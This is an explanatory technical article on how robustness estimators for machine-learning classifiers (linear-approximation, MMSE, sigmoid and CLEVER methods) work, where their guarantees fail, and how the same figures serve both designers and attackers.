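# Dual-use risks of tools that estimate the robustness of machine learning classifiers

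## What robustness estimators measure and who can use them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It might sort photographs by the object in them, emails into spam and legitimate mail, or software files into harmless and malicious. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which developers train on labelled examples. A trained network can be very accurate on ordinary inputs and still change its answer when someone alters an input slightly, sometimes by an amount too small for a person to see. A robustness estimator calculates a number for how well a classifier's decisions withstand such alterations. Engineers use this number to judge whether a network is fit for use and where it needs work. Someone who wants the network to fail can also use it, so robustness estimators are "dual-use", meaning that they can serve both protective and harmful purposes.

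### Margins and perturbations

The input to a classifier is a list of numbers, and the length of the list is called the dimension, written d. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so its dimension is 3,072. The classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. When an input changes, the margin still refers to the class predicted for the original input, so the decision changes when the margin falls below zero.

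A perturbation is a second list of d numbers that a person or a noisy sensor adds to the first. Several norms can measure its size. The Euclidean norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The maximum norm is the largest change to any one number. A change of 0.01 to each of the 3,072 values in the photograph has size 0.01 by the maximum norm and about 0.55 by the Euclidean norm, so readers need to know which norm a robustness figure uses to interpret it. Sizes below are Euclidean.

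### Worst case and average case

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, sorts researchers' questions about robustness into four kinds. Three concern the worst case: whether any perturbation within a given size changes the decision, how far away the nearest decision-changing perturbation is, and which perturbation does the most damage. The fourth is how likely a random perturbation is to change the decision. The tools discussed here mostly estimate either this distance or this probability.

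The minimum adversarial distance is the size of the smallest perturbation of an input that changes the classifier's decision. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, describe it as the distance from the input to the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class ties with another. They count a perturbation that lands exactly on the boundary as a change of decision, which makes "smallest" well defined.

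The failure probability is the chance that random noise of a stated kind changes the classifier's decision on an input. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) writes it as an integral over the noisy versions of the input on which the classifier fails, each weighted by how likely it is. One minus this probability is the average-case robustness, a term from *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024). Other papers call much the same thing probabilistic robustness or corruption robustness.

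Han and colleagues use two hypothetical inputs to explain why the average case needs its own measure. Near one input, 99 percent of points keep the original decision, compared with only 1 percent near the other. A test that checks only whether any nearby point changes the decision would label both inputs not robust. Webb and colleagues similarly argue that the minimum adversarial distance conveys little about how common failures are.

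Which robustness measure matters depends on where the perturbations come from. Attackers search for the worst direction, unlike natural causes such as rain on a camera lens. Zhao therefore ties worst-case measures to security and failure probabilities to safety, and Han and colleagues recommend the average case for understanding and debugging models. The division is sensible, but a low failure probability is weak evidence of robustness to attackers. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023) describes classifiers whose decision on an input can be changed by an arbitrarily small perturbation that random noise is extremely unlikely to produce, so random testing cannot efficiently detect the problem.

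Some robustness measures fall outside both categories. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, propose one that requires little computation. But it bounds the network's mean squared error under noise, and that error can grow without changing any of the network's decisions.

### A linear example

Consider a classifier with two classes and linear scores, meaning that each number in the input contributes a fixed weight times its value. The margin is then also linear, so its gradient, the list of rates at which the margin changes with each input number, is the same everywhere. Suppose that at some input the margin is 2 and the gradient has length 1.

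Moving directly against the gradient reduces the margin fastest, by 1 unit per unit of length. A perturbation of length 2/1 = 2 therefore brings the margin to zero, so the minimum adversarial distance is 2. The margin alone does not determine this distance. If the designer multiplied all scores by ten, the margin would become 20 and the gradient length 10, but the distance would stay at 2 because every decision would be the same.

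Now add independent Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every coordinate of the input. Only the part of the noise that lies along the gradient affects the margin, and this part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The decision changes when the noise takes away more than 2, which is four standard deviations. Writing Φ(z) for the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z, the failure probability is Φ(−4), about 3 in 100,000. The same result follows from a formula that Han and colleagues give for two linear classes:

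average-case robustness = Φ( margin / (noise standard deviation × gradient length) ) = Φ(4) ≈ 0.99997

The same classifier can have both this distance and this probability because random noise is much less likely to change the decision than a worst-case perturbation of the same length. Gaussian noise in d dimensions has a length of about √d times its standard deviation, or roughly 28 for the photograph with 3,072 numbers. This is fourteen times the length of the smallest perturbation that changes the decision, yet the noise almost always does not change it, because nearly all of the noise's length is in directions that do not affect the margin. Fawzi and colleagues prove more generally that, for linear classifiers, a perturbation in a random direction has to be longer than the worst-case one by a factor on the order of √d to change the decision. They extend the result to decision boundaries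 with small enough curvature.

### Bounds, estimates and guarantees

In the linear case, the distance can be calculated with a division, but for neural networks computing it exactly is usually infeasible. *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) cites a proof that exact certification is NP-complete even for networks with a very simple kind of unit, so the running time of every known method can become impractically long as networks grow. In practice, people bound or estimate the distance.

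An upper bound on the minimum adversarial distance is easy to obtain. If an attack finds a perturbation of size 3 that changes the decision, the distance is at most 3, and anyone can check this by running the classifier once. A lower bound requires a certificate, which is a proof, sometimes holding with a stated probability, that no perturbation below a given size changes the decision at one input. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) claimed the first formal guarantees of this type. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler derivation, which in the two-class case repeats the reasoning of the linear example. If the margin cannot fall by more than L, called a Lipschitz constant, per unit of length, then no perturbation shorter than margin/L can change the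 decision. For the linear classifier, L equals the gradient length, 1, so the lower bound is 2 and matches the upper bound that an attacker establishes by moving against the gradient. For a deep network, L is the steepest slope anywhere in the region around the input, which is hard to find.

An estimate does not prove an upper or lower bound on the true distance. Suppose an attack has succeeded at size 3 and a certificate covers perturbations up to 1.5, so the true distance lies between 1.5 and 3. An estimate of 2.4 may be close to the truth or well off, but an estimate of 3.5 is wrong. Errors of this second kind do occur. Weng and colleagues propose CLEVER, a score that estimates the lower bound from a sample of slopes, and Webb and colleagues object that it often exceeds a known upper bound.

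One noisy input that changes the classifier's decision proves that failures exist. A long run of noisy inputs without a failure shows only that failures are probably rare, because sampling cannot distinguish a failure probability of zero from one too small to detect.

Tit and colleagues pair soundness, which means never declaring a classifier robust at an input where it is not, with completeness, which means certifying the classifier whenever it is robust. A test that passes a classifier whenever an attack fails is complete, because no attack can succeed against a robust classifier, but it is not sound, because a weak attack can fail against a classifier that is not robust. Certificates based on loose lower bounds are sound but incomplete, because they fail to certify many robust classifiers. For a safety decision, unsoundness is worse. Even a sound certificate is local. *Beyond Robustness*,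 a 2021 work on tree-based classifiers, stresses that a proof at one input does not establish robustness at a neighbouring input that could have been in the test set instead, and its experiments show that the choice of test set can significantly change measured robustness.

Estimates can carry guarantees too, and these differ in when they apply. A finite-sample guarantee covers the number of samples that the tester actually drew. If 10,000 independent noisy copies of an input all keep the original decision, the tester can state with 95 percent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3 in 10,000, whatever the classifier looks like inside. In the linear example a run of 10,000 copies would come out clean about 73 percent of the time. The statement would be true but not very informative, since the real figure is ten times smaller. (Han and colleagues needed around 10,000 samples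 per input for plain sampling to settle on small image classifiers, so the number is realistic.)

An asymptotic guarantee is exact only in a limit, such as vanishing noise or infinitely many samples, and how close to the limit one must be is often left unspecified. A single method can combine asymptotic and non-asymptotic guarantees. Tit and colleagues' procedure controls its error for any number of simulated samples, but the formulas behind that control hold exactly only as the number of steps for refreshing each sample goes to infinity. Their experiments on trained networks use 20 or 40 steps. A guarantee's valid regime is the range of inputs, noise levels and sample sizes in which its assumptions hold closely enough for it to be used.

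### Access to the classifier

Which robustness estimators someone can run depends on their access to the model. The terminology for attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, includes the attacker's knowledge as a category. The usual distinction is between white-box access, which means knowing the model's weights and gradients, and black-box access, which means seeing only its answers to queries. These answers may be bare predictions or, as *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* (2025) notes, confidence scores. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, also describes "grey-box" attackers, who know part of the design and train a substitute model to practise on.

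Estimators also differ in the access they need. Some work from a linear approximation of the classifier, some from the largest gradients in a sample, and others from simulations of rare failures. The first two kinds generally need gradients. Simulation needs only queries if the classifier returns scores, and the estimator of Webb and colleagues works this way. For the linear classifier, lacking the weights only means more work. The owner can read the gradient directly from the weights, while an outsider who sees exact scores can recover it with d + 1 queries, or 3,073 for the photograph. A neural network has a different gradient at every input, so the outsider would have to repeat much of that work for each new input. Designers normally have their own classifiers' weights, but outsiders have them only if somebody has released or leaked them.

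### One number, two users

Weng and colleagues observe that research on adversarial examples aims both to devise effective attacks and to evaluate how robust models are. Some authors have said outright that an evaluation method could do harm. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), which studies corrupted model weights rather than perturbed inputs, closes by acknowledging that others could use its method of estimating damage to tamper with commercial networks.

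In the linear example, a distance of 2 tells a designer how fragile the decision is at this input. If most other inputs have distances of 10, the designer should repair the classifier here, by retraining it for a larger margin or a gentler slope. The same figure tells an attacker how far to push the input, and a list of such figures shows which input to start with. The distance doesn't include the direction to push, but anyone who computes the distance from the gradient already has the direction. The failure probability is less useful to an attacker. If it is 3 in 100,000, an attacker trying random noise would need over 30,000 attempts on average for each success. But some estimators of failure probability also produce a collection of failing inputs. Webb and colleagues suggest using these inputs to train more robust networks, but an attacker could also submit them to the classifier.

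This raises the questions of whether estimates that take little compute mainly help attackers find weak classifiers or help designers test and repair their own, and what happens when somebody trusts an estimate outside its valid regime. A small change to the linear example illustrates how large the error can be. Subtracting 0.01 times the squared length of the perturbation makes the margin curve slightly. At the input itself the margin is still 2 and the gradient length still 1, so the linear formula still returns a failure probability of 3 in 100,000. The minimum adversarial distance barely moves, from 2 to about 1.96. But the noise in 3,072 dimensions has a squared length of about 768, so the new term takes more than 7 away from a margin of 2, and the decision changes practically every time. Running ten noisy copies through the classifier would reveal the error, but a designer who adopted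 the formula to avoid sampling has no obvious reason to run them.

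## Estimates from a linear approximation of the classifier

The formula that gave the linear classifier a failure probability of 3 in 100,000 is the two-class case of a more general method. *Efficient Estimation of Local Robustness of Machine Learning Models* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) introduced the method, and their 2024 paper on average-case robustness extended it. The method replaces the neural network around one input with a linear classifier and calculates its failure probability. This takes seconds, while sampling can take hours. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the linear classifier matches the network over the whole range of the noise.

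### From sampling to a formula

Plain sampling, also called the Monte Carlo estimator, estimates robustness as the share of noisy copies for which the classifier's decision stays the same. It is slow because ten times the precision requires a hundred times as many copies. With the 10,000 copies per image that Han and colleagues use, the standard error is at most half a percentage point.

For a linear classifier, sampling is unnecessary. If there are C classes, the predicted class has C − 1 rivals, and there is a separate margin against each: the predicted class's score minus the rival's. Dividing this margin by the noise standard deviation times the length of the margin's gradient gives the scaled margin, which is the number of standard deviations of noise needed to reach a tie with that rival. It was 4 in the earlier example. The decision survives if the noise overcomes none of the rivals,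 so

average-case robustness = Φ_R(z₁, z₂, …, z_{C−1})

Here z₁, z₂ and so on are the scaled margins. Φ_R is the multivariate normal distribution function, which gives the probability that C − 1 standard Gaussian variables with correlations R all fall below their thresholds. The correlations are the cosines of the angles between the margins' gradients.

The robustness depends on these angles. Suppose there are two rivals, each with a scaled margin of 1. If both gradients point the same way, noise that doesn't change the decision to one rival doesn't change it to the other either, and the robustness is 84 percent. It is 71 percent if the gradients are at right angles and 68 percent if they point in opposite directions.

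### The Taylor and smoothed estimators

The Taylor estimator applies this formula to a neural network by taking the margins and gradients at the clean input and treating the network as linear around that point. *Meta-models for structural reliability and uncertainty quantification* (2012) describes an earlier use of this idea, an index that Cornell proposed in 1969 for judging whether a structure will hold. The index divides the mean of the structure's safety margin by the margin's standard deviation, which amounts to a linear approximation around the mean values of the inputs. With two classes, the Taylor estimator is the same calculation followed by Φ.

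A linear approximation that fits well at the input can fit badly at the distance where the noisy copies lie. Han and colleagues therefore propose a second version, the MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator, which uses the linear function that stays closest to the network's margin on average over the noise. Stein's lemma, a standard result, makes this function easy to find. Its slope is the average gradient over noisy copies of the input, and its value at the centre is the average margin over the same copies. Like Monte Carlo, the estimator uses sampling, but each sample contributes a whole gradient instead of a yes-or-no answer. Han and colleagues report that 5 to 10 samples are enough in practice.

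### The sigmoid shortcut

The multivariate normal distribution function has no closed form. Computing it can be slow when there are many classes, and designers cannot easily differentiate it, which they would need to do to train a network on the estimate. Han and colleagues replace it with

1 / (1 + e^(−z₁) + e^(−z₂) + … + e^(−z_{C−1}))

The derivation assumes that the rivals are independent, so the joint probability is the product of the individual probabilities. It approximates each probability by a sigmoid, the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), multiplies out the denominators and drops every term that involves more than one rival. The dropped terms vanish when all scaled margins are large.

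When the scaled margins are small, the dropped terms make up most of the denominator. Suppose there are ten classes, and the nine rivals are independent and all have a scaled margin of zero. Each rival has an even chance of staying behind, so the true robustness is 0.5 to the ninth power, or about 0.002. The shortcut gives 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, which is about fifty times too high, because it keeps only ten of the 512 terms in the multiplied-out denominator, each of which equals one.

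Large scaled margins cause a different error, because the sigmoid approaches one far more slowly than the Gaussian function does. For the two-class linear classifier with a scaled margin of 4, the shortcut gives a failure probability of 1.8 percent, but the true figure is 3 in 100,000. Han and colleagues plot the two functions against each other for a CIFAR-10 network and find close agreement, but this kind of error is hard to see in a plot of robustness values near one. The shortcut is unsuitable for an engineer who needs a failure probability and not just a robustness close to one.

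The linear approximation also shows why a classifier's confidence is a poor guide to its robustness. Most classifiers convert their scores into confidences with the softmax function, which is the same expression as the robustness estimate except that the margins are not divided by the noise and the gradient lengths. The confidence and the robustness estimate agree only if the gradients all have the same length and the designer picks a matching scale. Multiplying every score by ten, for example, raises the confidence but doesn't change the robustness.

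### Speed and measured accuracy

Han and colleagues timed the estimators on ResNet18, a common network design, using 50 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On an ordinary processor, Monte Carlo with 10,000 copies per image took 1 hour, 41 minutes and 11 seconds. The Taylor estimator took 8 seconds, and the MMSE estimator with five samples took 41 seconds.

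These times in the table imply speed-ups of about 760 and 150 times, but the text beside it gives 35 and 17. The smaller numbers fit another set of timings in the appendix, from a graphics processor that handled many noisy copies at once. In those timings, Monte Carlo took 35 seconds, Taylor under 1 second and MMSE 2 seconds. The 2023 version puts "at least" before 35 and 17.

Monte Carlo takes 0.7 seconds on the graphics processor to process 10,000 noisy copies of one image, so there is little reason to accept an approximation when testing only a few images. At that rate, Monte Carlo would take about two hours for all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, while the Taylor method would take less than four minutes.

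The speed advantage also depends on the user's access to the classifier. For an outsider who needs 3,073 queries to get the gradients at each image, the Taylor estimator saves only about two-thirds of the 10,000 queries that Monte Carlo uses. The MMSE estimator with five samples would need over 15,000 queries.

Han and colleagues compared the estimators' accuracy against Monte Carlo on four image collections. The MMSE estimator came closest, Taylor was slightly less accurate and softmax was clearly worse. All the linear approximations became less accurate as the noise grew, except on linear models, where they were accurate at every noise level. The comparison has two limitations. First, the MMSE estimator used 500 samples in the accuracy tests but only five in the main timings. On the ordinary processor, 100 samples took about 14 minutes, so 500 would take around 70, not far below the 101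 minutes Monte Carlo took. Second, Monte Carlo used 10,000 copies, which is too few to check estimates as small as one in a million.

Han and colleagues also trained networks with a penalty on large gradients, which makes them more robust and closer to linear. The MMSE estimator stayed accurate at higher noise levels on these networks. This helps designers confirm that a repair worked. It also means that the estimator is least reliable on fragile networks, which are the ones testers most need to identify.

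### A curved margin in 100 dimensions

The curved classifier at the end of the previous section showed that the linear formula can fail at one noise level. A second example shows where the failure begins. Let the input have 100 dimensions, and let the margin after a perturbation e be

margin = 1 − e₁ − |e|²

where e₁ is the first coordinate of the perturbation and |e|² is its squared length. The noise is Gaussian with variance s²/100 in each coordinate, so its typical length is s. At the clean input the margin is 1 and the gradient has length 1. The noise along the gradient has a standard deviation of s/10, so the Taylor estimate of the failure probability is Φ(−10/s).

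The linear formula leaves out |e|², which is close to s² for nearly every draw of the noise. At s = 1 this term cancels the entire margin, so the decision depends on small fluctuations. The table compares the estimates with the true failure probability and assumes unlimited samples for the MMSE estimator.

| Noise length s | Taylor | MMSE, unlimited samples | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁹ | 4 × 10⁻⁵¹ | below 10⁻¹⁸ |
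| 0.8 | 4 × 10⁻³⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 6 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.5 | 0.48 |

At s = 0.5 all three figures are negligible, so a designer could safely rely on the Taylor estimate. At s = 1 the Taylor estimate is still below 10⁻²², but the classifier fails about half the time. A designer could not detect this change from the Taylor estimate, because it uses only the margin and gradient at the clean input, which do not depend on the noise.

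The MMSE estimator does much better because averaging the margin over noisy copies recovers the lost s². Its estimate is nearly right at s = 1 but about a thousand times too low at s = 0.8, because it treats |e|² as a constant and so misses the failures caused by fluctuations in |e|².

Structural engineers have long known that curvature causes errors, but their corrections do not work in this example. The first-order reliability method, which grew out of work by Hasofer and Lind in 1974, makes its linear approximation at the nearest failing point instead of at the mean. Here that point is 0.62 away, or 6.2 standard deviations at s = 1, and the method gives a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰. *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025) describes the method as suited to problems with few random variables and moderate curvature, but even a small photograph has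 thousands of variables. *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment* (2021) describes a correction by Breitung that uses the curvatures at the nearest failing point. Breitung's formula is asymptotic, and in this example it gives a value of around 60 million, which cannot be a probability.

### Limits and error bounds

The method relies on five limits, and different parts of it need different ones:

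- The Taylor estimator needs small noise. How small depends on the curvature, which the estimator does not measure.
- The error bounds for both estimators need a high dimension, so that the squared length of the noise is nearly constant. In the curved example, a higher dimension would not cure the MMSE estimator. The fluctuations in |e|² shrink as the dimension grows, but the noise along the gradient shrinks at the same rate.
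- The error bound for the MMSE estimator needs infinitely many samples. With five samples at s = 1, the estimated failure probability in the curved example often lands as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7.
- The sigmoid shortcut needs large scaled margins against every rival, and even then it gets only the robustness right and not the failure probability.
- For noise that is independent across coordinates but not Gaussian, the formula needs a high dimension and a technical requirement called Lyapunov's condition, which in effect prevents a few coordinates from dominating the sum. Suppose the margin depends on a single pixel with slope 1, and the noise adds or subtracts 0.5 there with equal chance. At a margin of 0.4 the formula gives a failure probability of 21 percent, and the truth is 50 percent. At a margin of 0.6 it gives 12 percent, and the truth is zero.

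Han and colleagues prove bounds on the error of both estimators for quadratic margins, like the one in the example. But they assume that the margin curves upwards, so the true margin is always at least as large as its linear approximation. The Taylor estimator can then only overstate the failure probability. The theorem does not cover the dangerous case, in which the margin curves downwards and a weak classifier looks safe.

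The proofs also contain two slips that make the bounds too small. One is in the proof for the Taylor estimator. When noise in d dimensions has typical length σ, its standard deviation along any one direction is σ/√d, but the proof uses σ. For two classes, the stated bound is about 0.4 × σ × (largest curvature coefficient) / (gradient length), and it should be √d times larger. For example, with a margin of 0.003 − e₁ + |e|² in 100 dimensions, which curves upwards as the theorem requires, the stated bound at σ = 0.3 is 0.12. The Taylor estimate of the failure probability is 0.46 and the true value is about 0.001, so the error is almost four times the bound.

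The other mistake arises when there are several rival classes. The estimate goes wrong if the approximation is wrong for any one of them, so the bound should add the errors for each class. The published bound multiplies them, which gives the chance that the approximation is wrong for all of them. If the margin for one rival class is almost perfectly linear, the product is almost zero, however curved the other margins are.

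Correcting both slips gives a valid but weak high-dimensional bound for quadratic margins of either curvature. In the curved example the bound is about 4 × s, so it guarantees an error below 0.01 only when s is below 0.0025, although the actual error is negligible even at s = 0.5. A designer can therefore prove that the estimator is accurate only in a far smaller range than the one in which it works. In the rest of that larger range, the designer can check the estimate only by sampling.

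### Ranking inputs by vulnerability

Estimates can be wrong in absolute terms and still rank inputs correctly. People often want rankings, whether to choose which images to collect more of or which to attack first. Both of Han and colleagues' case studies use the MMSE estimator for such comparisons.

In one case study, Han and colleagues looked for vulnerable images. For each CIFAR-10 class, they took the 25 images with the highest estimated robustness and the 25 with the lowest, 500 images in all. They trained a small network to tell the two groups apart and held out a tenth of the images for testing. The network sorted 92 percent of the held-out images correctly, compared with 58 percent when the groups were formed by softmax confidence instead. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 74 and 55 percent. The images with low robustness tended to have neutral colours and little contrast between object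 and background.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. The CIFAR-10 test used only 50 images, so 58 percent could be the result of guessing. More importantly, the small network learned to predict the score, not whether noise changes the decision. Any score that tracks something visible, such as brightness, would do well on this test even if it were unrelated to robustness. The result shows that the most and least robust images look different. The evidence that the score measures robustness comes from the comparison with Monte Carlo.

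The other case study examines whether a network is equally robust for all classes. The CIFAR-10 network's decisions on frogs withstand noise better than its decisions on airplanes, a weakness that an average over all classes would hide. For this case study, Han and colleagues also computed the distributions with Monte Carlo, and the two sets closely agree, so this application is better supported than the other.

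Ranking images by the margin alone takes even less computation, because it needs only one run of the classifier and no gradients. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compared this ranking with one based on the minimum adversarial distance, which they estimated by attacking each of 10,000 test images. For most of the networks they studied, all trained on adversarial examples to make them robust, the two rankings agreed well. The rank correlation was as high as 0.86, which means that about 93 percent of pairs of images were in the same order. Agreement was much weaker for two CIFAR-10 networks, and for these they trained an add-on that predicts a better substitute for the margin from the network's internal features.

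Han and colleagues found only a mild relationship between softmax confidence and average-case robustness, even in their more robust networks. This is compatible with the result of Ngnawé and colleagues, who trained their networks differently and ranked inputs by distance to the nearest failure rather than by how often random noise causes failures. Han and colleagues also found that the relationship strengthens as networks become more robust. Similarly, Ngnawé and colleagues caution that distances may mean little in fragile networks, where every input is close to the decision boundary. A ranking that takes little compute and works on a well-trained network may therefore fail on a weak one.

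*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) also uses linear approximations to rank inputs by distance. It studies classifiers that first identify human-readable concepts in an input and then decide from those. Its "attackability score" is essentially one divided by the size of the smallest change in the concepts that alters the decision. For non-linear models, it computes this distance from a local linear approximation and describes the result as a conservative lower bound, but the result is not always a lower bound. In the curved example, the linear distance is 1 and the true distance is 0.62, so the approximation makes the input look safer than it is.

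*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) calls an input "first-order certifiably robust" if no allowed perturbation changes its score in the linear approximation. This does not certify that the classifier is robust at that input. For example, if the margin is 1 − 100|e|², where e is the perturbation, the gradient at the input is zero, but a perturbation of length 0.1 in any direction brings the margin to zero. The paper also uses a finite sample to bound the share of inputs that an attacker could flip in the linearised model. This bound accounts for sampling error but not for the error of the linear approximation.

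A designer can test the accuracy of the linear approximation. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) compares the largest drop in the margin that the approximation predicts with the drop that an attack achieves, after one step and after many. In the curved example, the approximation predicts that a step of length 0.62 along the worst direction will reduce the margin by 0.62, but the step reduces it by 1, which shows that the margin is curved. A single step of this kind is not a sufficient test for random noise. If the margin curved only in the 99 directions at right angles to the gradient, the step would match the prediction exactly, but noise with s = 1 would still change the decision almost half the time.

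## Estimates from the largest gradients in a sample

The linear approximation uses only the slope of the margin at the clean input. Weng and colleagues' CLEVER score instead divides the margin by the steepest slope in a neighbourhood of the input, estimated from a random sample of gradients. If the sample misses a steep region, the score can make a fragile classifier look robust.

### The bound behind the score

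For a given rival class and radius R, the local Lipschitz constant, L, is the length of the longest gradient that the margin against that rival has within distance R of the input. No perturbation shorter than both margin/L and R can change the decision to the rival. With several rivals, the smallest of these distances applies. Most modern networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. The margins of these networks have kinks where no gradient exists, so Weng and colleagues use one-sided slopes to extend the bound to such networks.

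The bound is a certificate only if the value used for L is at least as large as the true one. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) cites a proof that exact computation is NP-hard for Euclidean distances and gives an exact method for two other norms. According to *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022), that method handled networks of up to tens of neurons. Multiplying together the maximum factors by which each layer can stretch its input also gives a valid L, but typically one so large that the certificate is useless. The 2022 paper compromises between these two methods by calculating limits on the gradient layer by layer. CLEVER works on networks of practical size, but it doesn't prove that its estimate of L is large enough.

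### Fitting the largest slope

CLEVER draws points uniformly from the ball of radius R around the input and computes the gradient of the margin at each. Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 points, with R = 5. They kept only the largest gradient norm in each batch, fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to these 500 values, and took the upper endpoint of the fitted distribution as L. The score is the smaller of margin/L and R.

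The choice of distribution comes from the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Take the maximum of n independent draws from one distribution, and suppose that, after suitable shifting and rescaling, its distribution settles into a limit as n grows. If the limit is not concentrated on a single value, it must be a Gumbel, a Fréchet or a reverse Weibull distribution. *Provably Safeguarding a Classifier from OOD and Adversarial Samples* (2025), which uses the same theory to protect a classifier from unusual inputs, matches the three to exponential, heavy and bounded tails. The reverse Weibull distribution function is

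G(y) = exp( −((a − y)/b)^c ) for y below a, and 1 from a upwards

where b sets the scale, c the shape, and a is the endpoint that CLEVER needs.

This guarantee is asymptotic, and its conditions may not hold even though the gradients have bounded length. Weng and colleagues argue that the bound forces the limiting distribution to have an endpoint, but it only rules out the Fréchet distribution. In the limit, the maxima of some bounded quantities follow a Gumbel distribution, which has no endpoint.

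A further difficulty is that the gradient of a ReLU network takes only finitely many values. Weng and colleagues prove this in their appendix for networks with one hidden layer, and it is also true of deeper ones. With enough draws, the maximum equals the largest of these values, so its limiting distribution is a single point, which the theorem excludes. There may be so many values that batches of 1,024 look as if they came from a smooth distribution, but in that case the reverse Weibull is a convenient curve to fit and does not follow from the theorem.

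The method can work well when the slope varies smoothly. For the curved margin in 100 dimensions discussed earlier, 1 − e₁ − |e|², the linear approximation put the nearest failure at distance 1, while the true distance was 0.62. With R = 1, the longest gradient has length 3, so the exact bound is 0.33. The longest of 512,000 sampled gradients has a length of about 2.6. The fitted endpoint cannot be below that length, so the score is at most 0.39, well below the true distance.

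The estimate requires a great deal of computation. On one graphics card of the time, a batch took 2.9 seconds for MobileNet, a compact image classifier, and 8.9 seconds for the larger Inception-v3. At those speeds, 500 batches take about 24 minutes for MobileNet and 74 minutes for Inception-v3, for one image and one rival class. Weng and colleagues found that 50 or 100 batches usually give nearly the same score. An outsider who needs 3,073 queries per gradient would need about 1.6 billion queries for a full 500-batch run on a small photograph.

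### A missed steep region

Suppose the margin is 1 and the fitted endpoint is 2, so the score is 1/2 = 0.5. If the steepest slope in the ball is really 20, the bound guarantees only that the true distance is at least 1/20 = 0.05. If the slope towards the decision boundary is 2 for a distance of 0.1 and 20 after that, the margin falls to 0.8 and then reaches zero after another 0.04. The decision changes at a distance of 0.14, so the score is more than three times too high.

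The sample can miss a region that spans most of the ball's radius, because in 3,072 dimensions almost all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface. The part within 99.5 percent of the radius holds about one five-millionth of the volume, so 512,000 uniform draws would miss it nine times out of ten. With R = 5, nearly every gradient comes from a point at least 4.97 away from the input. On the CIFAR-10 networks that Weng and colleagues tested, attacks changed decisions at average distances between about 0.15 and 2.1. The score therefore depends on the assumption that slopes far beyond the decision boundary are at least as steep as those on the way to it.

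Weng and colleagues checked the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the gap between a sample and a proposed distribution. For most networks, the test rejected the reverse Weibull for 1 percent of images or fewer. This is weak support for the fit, because a fair test at the 5 percent level would reject even a correct distribution 5 percent of the time. Rates so far below that suggest that the test is lenient, as it tends to be when the distribution's parameters are estimated from the same data. More importantly, the test compares the curve only with the gradients in the sample, so a steep region that the sample missed would not affect the result.

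*Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) uses the same fit to plan safe movements for robots. It adds a margin based on the standard error of the endpoint, so that the estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. The margin accounts for uncertainty about the fitted curve but not for regions the sample missed, because missing a region does not increase the standard error.

### Scores against attacks and proven constants

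A CLEVER score is wrong whenever it exceeds the distance of a successful attack. Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with attack distances on eleven networks, using an attack by Carlini and Wagner that searches for small perturbations that make a network predict a chosen class. The table gives average Euclidean distances for some of these networks. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits.

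| Network | Target class | Distance found by attack | CLEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | random | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| Inception-v3 | random | 0.595 | 0.466 |
| Simple CIFAR-10 network | runner-up | 0.262 | 0.599 |
| MNIST network | random | 2.005 | 1.227 |
| MNIST network with capped units | random | 1.923 | 2.565 |

The score was wrong on some individual images, even though the averages for the two large networks look reasonable. For Inception-v3, it exceeded the attack's distance on 15 to 25 percent of images, depending on the target class, though usually by little. For ResNet-50 and MobileNet, it did so on at most 4 percent. The true error rates are at least this high, because a better attack could only lower the distances. In the maximum norm, the score never exceeded an attack's distance on these three networks, but it was often five or more times smaller than the distance, which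 leaves more room for error.

The last two rows are more worrying for a designer. Capping the output of each unit was a proposed defence, and Weng and colleagues took its higher CLEVER scores as evidence that it works. On MNIST the score doubled, while the attack needed slightly smaller perturbations than before. The same happened with the other two choices of target. A capped unit has zero slope above its cap, which may be why the sampled gradients were small. A designer who relied on CLEVER would have adopted a defence that left the classifier about as easy to attack as before.

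*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) compared CLEVER's estimates of L with those of a provably correct method. CLEVER's were about 1 percent too low on average. But at one point in the training of a network with 3,000 neurons, CLEVER estimated L at around 127, when every other estimate for that network was below 4. The provably correct method showed that 127 was wrong, and the paper points out that nobody could have recognised the error without it. Overestimating L in this way makes a classifier look more fragile than it is.

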